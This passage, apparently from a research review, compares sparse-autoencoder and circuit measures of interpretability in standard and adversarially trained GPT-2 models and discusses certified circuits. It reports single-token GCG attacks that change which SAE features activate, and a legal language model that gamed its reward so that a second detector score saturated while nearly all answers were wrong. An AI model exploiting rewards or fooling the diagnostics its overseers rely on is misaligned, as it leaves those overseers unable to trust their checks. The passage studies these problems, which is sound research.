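The count also depends on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues varied the SAE's dictionary size on a task with a known, limited number of meaningful features. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing with the dictionary because the SAE split single features into several. With a stronger penalty it levelled off, and with an extreme one the SAE suppressed features altogether. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings and not treating F as a literal number of features. Their own figures support this caution, since the paper gives 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a caption for the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

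Even with identical settings, an SAE may suit one network's activations better than another's, which would bias the comparison. It can also miss features that are not simple directions or that extend over several layers.

*Position* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs produce plausible interpretations even for networks with random, untrained weights, so interpretable features don't prove that a network is orderly. Feature labels can also be too vague to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found a collision rate of 82.1% in a public set of expert-written labels, where a collision means that the same label describes more than one feature. Counting labelled features would therefore be a poor way to compare two networks.

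### Two matched versions of GPT-2 Small

Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2 Small goes further by measuring both features and circuits in the same models. He first tried to train both versions from scratch. The ordinary one chose the right name to complete a sentence only 55.4% of the time, so it had not learned the behaviour he wanted to study. Another model, trained against a one-step attack, had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under ten-step PGD.

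He then started from OpenAI's released model and trained seven copies on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had ordinary training and served as the standard model. The other six minimised

(1 − α) × clean loss + α × attacked loss

with α set to 0.2 or 0.5. The attack took ten PGD steps on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. It could move each vector by 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length.

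Elimadi compared an adversarially trained copy with the standard model only if the copy passed two tests. The first was indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the keys to". The copy had to prefer the right name, here Anna, in at least 85% of 1,000 prompts. The second test checked for gradient masking by requiring the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to differ by no more than 0.10.

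All six copies passed the first test with at least 99.4%, and four passed the second. Of those four, Elimadi chose the one whose loss rose least under a ten-step attack, by 0.36 compared with 1.64 for the standard model. But he had used the same attack in training, and he did not report a stronger attack or one that changes the text itself, so "robust" here means resistant to small changes in the embeddings.

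### Lower error and fewer active features

Elimadi trained three SAEs of the same design on each model. The average reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, and its worst SAE had a lower error than the standard model's best.

Simpler activations could produce this result without any change in overlap, and Elimadi's other measurements make that explanation more likely. He calculated the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations mainly vary:

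participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. It was 3.82 for the standard model and 3.72 for the robust one. He cites this ratio and a related measure as evidence that the robust model's activations really are simpler, whatever SAE one uses. But the SAE error seems to follow the participation ratio more closely than it follows robustness. Across the six adversarially trained copies, his figures give a correlation of 0.85 between the error and the participation ratio, and only 0.17 between the error and the rise in loss under attack. Six models are too few to settle the matter.

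The difference in active features was larger. On the IOI prompts, the robust model had 26% fewer SAE units active at the relevant words (1,196 against 1,612). To estimate how much each unit contributed to the answer, Elimadi multiplied its gradient by the change in its activation when the two names swapped places. Reaching 90% of the total contribution took 276 units in the robust model and 343 in the standard one. These are 23% and 21% of the active units, so the robust model needed fewer units because it had fewer active, not because the contributions were more concentrated.

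### Circuit size depends on the faithfulness required

Having fewer features to inspect would be most useful if the computation that connects them were smaller too. Elimadi treated each model as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks, with 32,491 connections. He used gradients to estimate how much each connection matters to the IOI answer, kept the k most important ones, and gave the rest the values they take when the names in the prompt are swapped. Faithfulness is then

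F(k) = (circuit's score − swapped score) / (full model's score − swapped score)

The score is the model's output for the right name minus its output for the wrong one. If the full model scores 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the swapped one, a circuit that scores 3.2 on the original has a faithfulness of (3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 90%.

The table gives the first circuit size on Elimadi's grid that reached each level, with its share of all connections:

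| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 (1.6%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

At 70% of behaviour explained, the standard model has the smaller partial circuit. The two models tie at 85%, the minimum Elimadi accepts for a faithful circuit. Above that level, the robust model's circuit is clearly smaller. Explaining 95% of behaviour takes almost half of the standard model's connections but about a sixteenth of the robust model's.

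The grid is coarse, because each step from 1,000 connections upwards doubles the size. An entry of 1,000 means the true figure is between 513 and 1,000, and an entry of 4,000 means it is between 2,001 and 4,000. These ranges don't overlap, so the grid did not create the gap at 90%. It may exaggerate the gap, though, since the standard circuit was already 89% faithful with 2,000 connections.

The eightfold gap at 95% is less reliable. The robust circuit was 97% faithful with 2,000 connections but only 92% faithful with 4,000, presumably because some of the added connections make the wrong name more likely. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000, a twofold gap.

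All four qualifying robust copies needed fewer connections than the standard model at both 90% and 95%, but these comparisons are not independent because they share a single standard model. A second pair, trained on a different collection of web text, is better evidence. Its robust model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while its standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. Elimadi measured the circuits on one set of 200 prompts and did not repeat the standard training with another random seed, so it is unclear how much the sizes vary by chance.

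### The cost on a second task

IOI was the only task on which the models performed equally well. The second task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The score is the total probability assigned to later years minus that assigned to the rest. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, about a third lower. Scores fell steadily across the six copies as robustness increased.

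The robust model also had 36% fewer active SAE units on this task, but it may need fewer because it performs the task worse. Its advantage in circuit size was also less consistent. Both models first passed 90% faithfulness with 256 connections, and the robust model needed fewer only at 95% (2,000 against 8,000). The large gap at 90% on IOI may therefore be specific to that task.

Matching the models on IOI accuracy also leaves some doubt, because both score above 99% but the robust model could still favour the right name by a smaller margin, and faithfulness depends on that margin. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, and Elimadi tested one architecture and one kind of adversarial training. His results are good evidence that separable features and small circuits do not always occur together, but much weaker evidence that robust language models in general have smaller circuits.

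### SAE features can change with one word

Both kinds of SAE measurement assume that the active units reflect what the model represents. Li, Srinivas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by attacking the SAE instead of the model's answer. They adapted GCG, the text attack from the jailbreak trials, to replace or add one token so that different SAE units became active. They ran the attack on Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2.

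Attacks using a single token were often enough to change which units a text activated. In Gemma 2 9B, the attack left only about 20% to 30% of the most active units unchanged. In another version, meant to make a text activate the same units as an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap between them. The attack could also switch off about 90% of the individual units that Li and colleagues selected. It consistently failed to switch on the least active units, probably because many of them never respond to anything.

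Li and colleagues checked whether the model's own representation had changed by training simple classifiers on its activations to detect a broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, these classifiers missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the SAE is fragile even where the model is stable. However, each classifier tested only one broad concept. Replacing "bomb" with "virus" leaves a request harmful but changes its subject, so the SAE units should change too.

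Synonyms are a fairer test because they should preserve the meaning. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym that was not chosen adversarially, about 30% of the most active units changed. The specific units that Li and colleagues tracked did not switch on or off, so the instability affects the overall list of active units more than it affects each unit in it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that rewording the input changed which SAE units were most active in five families of language model, by amounts that differed widely between families. After one synonym replacement, about 11 of the 20 most active units stayed in the top 20 in GPT-2, and 17 or 18 did in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. After a full paraphrase, about 5 stayed in GPT-2 and 14 in Gemma 2 2B.

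Some of this change comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-synonym replacements, and Ladner and Althoff expect the main features to stay the same only if the model is robust. Retraining one of GPT-2's SAEs to stay accurate on altered inputs lowered the proven upper limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 units could be proven to remain.

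This instability matters less for Elimadi's counts, which combine 1,000 prompts, than for reading the features of a single prompt. It matters more for defences such as that of Saiyed and colleagues, in which later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ladner and Althoff tested an adversarially trained model. Repeating the synonym test on Elimadi's two models would show whether robust training also makes features more stable.

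### Circuits with guarantees

Circuits can be unstable too, since the circuit that researchers find depends on the examples they use to define the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* offers a remedy that works with any method of finding circuits. It makes 1,000 random selections from the examples, leaving out each example with a fixed probability, and searches for a circuit in each selection. A component stays in the final circuit only if nearly all the searches include it. The method then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the decisions it has certified would survive a limited number of changes to the set of examples. That number is

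r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where p is the probability of leaving out an example and τ is the share of searches that must agree. With the usual settings for image networks, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. The guarantee then covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. Larger sets of examples allow higher values of p and stronger guarantees.

The certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, they kept 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary method, and the circuits from both methods always gave the right answer. In image networks, the certified circuits were 94% accurate on a set of unusually difficult photographs, compared with 7% for the full network. These figures should be read with caution because each class has its own circuit, which was tested only on images of that class. A "crocodile" circuit can therefore score well by being biased towards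 that answer, without recognising crocodiles any better than the full network does.

This guarantee covers changes to the set of examples, but not small changes to an input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) address small input changes with software that can prove statements about every input within a perturbation budget. They remove a component only if the circuit provably stays close to the full network for all of those inputs. Circuits found by the usual method of testing sample inputs met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits met it every time and were 2% to 26% larger. Finding one took three to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for the usual method, and their method works only on small image networks so far. Elimadi measured faithfulness on unattacked prompts, so his circuits may stop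 matching the models under attack.

Hadad and colleagues also show why the size of a discovered circuit can mislead. If three components output x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each is 0 or 1, and the network combines them with "exclusive or", the two copies of x₁ cancel and the answer is always x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time will keep all three. Removing both copies leaves only the x₂ component, which gives the right answer. Elimadi's circuit sizes also come from one search method, so part of the difference between his models could be due to how well the method suits each of them.

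### When a measure becomes a training target

The adversarial training loss has no term for sparse autoencoder (SAE) error, effective feature count or circuit size, so an improvement in one of these measures is some evidence that the network has become simpler. The evidence would be much weaker if training had optimised that measure directly.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure reflects the real goal plus some error, and training can raise the score through either. The highest-scoring models are still better ones if the goal can reach more extreme values than the error, but if the error can reach more extreme values, further optimisation becomes useless and can even do harm.

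The four-feature example shows how this could happen with effective features, a measure that Bereska and colleagues suggest building into training objectives. Four equally active features in two neurons give an F of 4. A network trained to lower F could make the first feature's activations ten times as large. The shares would become 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08, and F would fall to 2.2, so superposition would appear to have almost halved. But the directions would not have moved, and the first feature would interfere with the reading of the others ten times as strongly.

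Ladner and Althoff require an SAE to reconstruct activations accurately as well as have stable features, because an SAE with the same units active for every input would have perfectly stable features but reveal nothing about the model. Readable gradients have also failed in practice as a sign of robustness, in the network that Chan and colleagues trained to have them.

A separate diagnostic helps only if it is independent of the training target. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal language model whose training rewarded superficial features of good answers. A second score, meant to detect whether the model was exploiting this reward, ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards it was close to 0.99 for nearly every answer, and almost all the answers were wrong.

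One precaution is to keep some measures out of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for a model designed around labelled concepts. One of its four tests, whether each concept points to words with related meanings, has no corresponding term in the training objective. For a network trained to have fewer effective features, another statistic from the same SAE would be a poor check, because the same change in activations could improve both. Measuring circuit size or asking people to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs would be better.
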